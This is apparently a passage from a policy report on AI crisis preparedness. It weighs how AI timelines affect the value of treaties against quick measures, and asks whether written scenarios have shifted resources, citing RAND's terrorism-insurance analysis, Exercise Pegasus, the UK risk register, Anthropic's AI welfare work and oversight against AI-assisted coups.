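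Suppose a finished treaty would be worth ten crisis centres. With a 50% chance of being ready in time, it is worth five, and with a 5% chance, half of one. Short timelines therefore favour quick measures, such as naming a lead agency or changing an army's terms for buying AI, while long timelines make treaties, new institutions and trained staff more attractive. But long timelines are not a reason to postpone slow projects, since work on a treaty that takes ten years to complete would have to begin by 2030 for it to be ready at Erdil's median date.

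Timelines also interact with other uncertainties. If AI turns out to be easy to make safe, for example, an early arrival might be better than a late one, according to Convergence Analysis. It also points out that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners eventually have to judge which scenarios are likelier. With capability-based planning, they can postpone that judgement but probably not avoid it. The pilot's scenarios mostly suit a world of fast progress. Every one fits at least two of the British government's five AI scenarios for 2030, but only about 14% fit "Slow Burn", in which progress slows.

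Quick measures may only delay a catastrophe. Convergence Analysis notes that if a policy held the risk of existential catastrophe at 1% a year, the chance of one within a century would still be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A government could reasonably start with the measures that lower the risk soonest, as long as it also funds work that could keep lowering it.

### Have written scenarios moved money, staff or rules?

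People who write up neglected scenarios hope that resources will follow. In several cases something did follow, but it is usually hard to show that the writing caused it. Successes are also easier to find than scenarios that everyone ignored, so these cases cannot show how often such writing succeeds.

The most direct links between scenarios and planning come from outside AI. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, US planning scenarios from the mid-2000s, which focused heavily on terrorism, were still shaping the country's list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed. This influence was not entirely beneficial.

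Britain's Cabinet Office says that initial findings from Exercise Pegasus, the country's largest pandemic exercise, "informed" the pandemic strategy it published in March 2026, although the government would surely have written some kind of strategy after COVID-19 anyway.

RAND, where researchers developed robust decision making, says its analysis influenced Congress. In 2007, Congress was debating whether to renew federal terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, assuming that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured victims of a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND tested thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that the insurance would save taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about those payments. Congress renewed the programme. RAND's account of its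 own influence is not independent evidence, and property owners and insurers had their own reasons to want the insurance.

There is less evidence that AI scenarios have influenced governments. The Government Office for Science says that departments have widely used its AI scenarios to stress-test policies, which shows demand for the scenarios but not that any policy changed as a result.

Loss of control is also now in an official risk register. When asked whether the next National Risk Register would include it, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the technology department's own AI risk register already did. The reply mentioned no staff or money for addressing the risk, and the National Risk Register published that July still treated AI as a chronic risk.

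The best-documented gain in staff is in AI welfare. Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher* reported that Kyle Fish had become Anthropic's first full-time employee in the field in mid-September 2024. Fish co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, which urged companies to prepare for AI systems that might matter morally. The paper came out after Fish had joined, so its publication cannot explain the appointment. According to *Anthropic's model welfare announcement*, Fish had earlier helped launch Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that works on AI welfare. The same small group of people was therefore writing about the problem, founding organisations and taking jobs at the company, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the argument from that of the people making it.

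Anthropic later started a research programme on model welfare. The Decoder's *Anthropic begins research into whether advanced AI could have experiences* says the company was interested in models' preferences, signs of distress and "practical, low-cost interventions". Its later decisions to let models leave abusive conversations and to preserve old models fit that description well, so the programme may have led to them. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* says that Anthropic now has a team for the subject and works with Eleos to interview its model Claude. The field has also grown elsewhere, and *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* (2026) lists three training programmes with fellowships or mentoring on digital sentience. Chatbots that talk about their feelings to millions of people may have attracted as much of this interest as any paper.

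Barak notes that Claude's Constitution, which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, has a section on avoiding problematic concentrations of power. This resembles Forethought's advice to train AI to refuse to help with coups, but that does not show that one led to the other. Barak doubts that such a rule can do much alone. A model in a classified military system may know too little about the outside world to recognise a coup, and armies will press for models that rarely refuse orders. He would rely more on outside oversight, which needs staff, legal powers and access to strong AI as well as a written rule.
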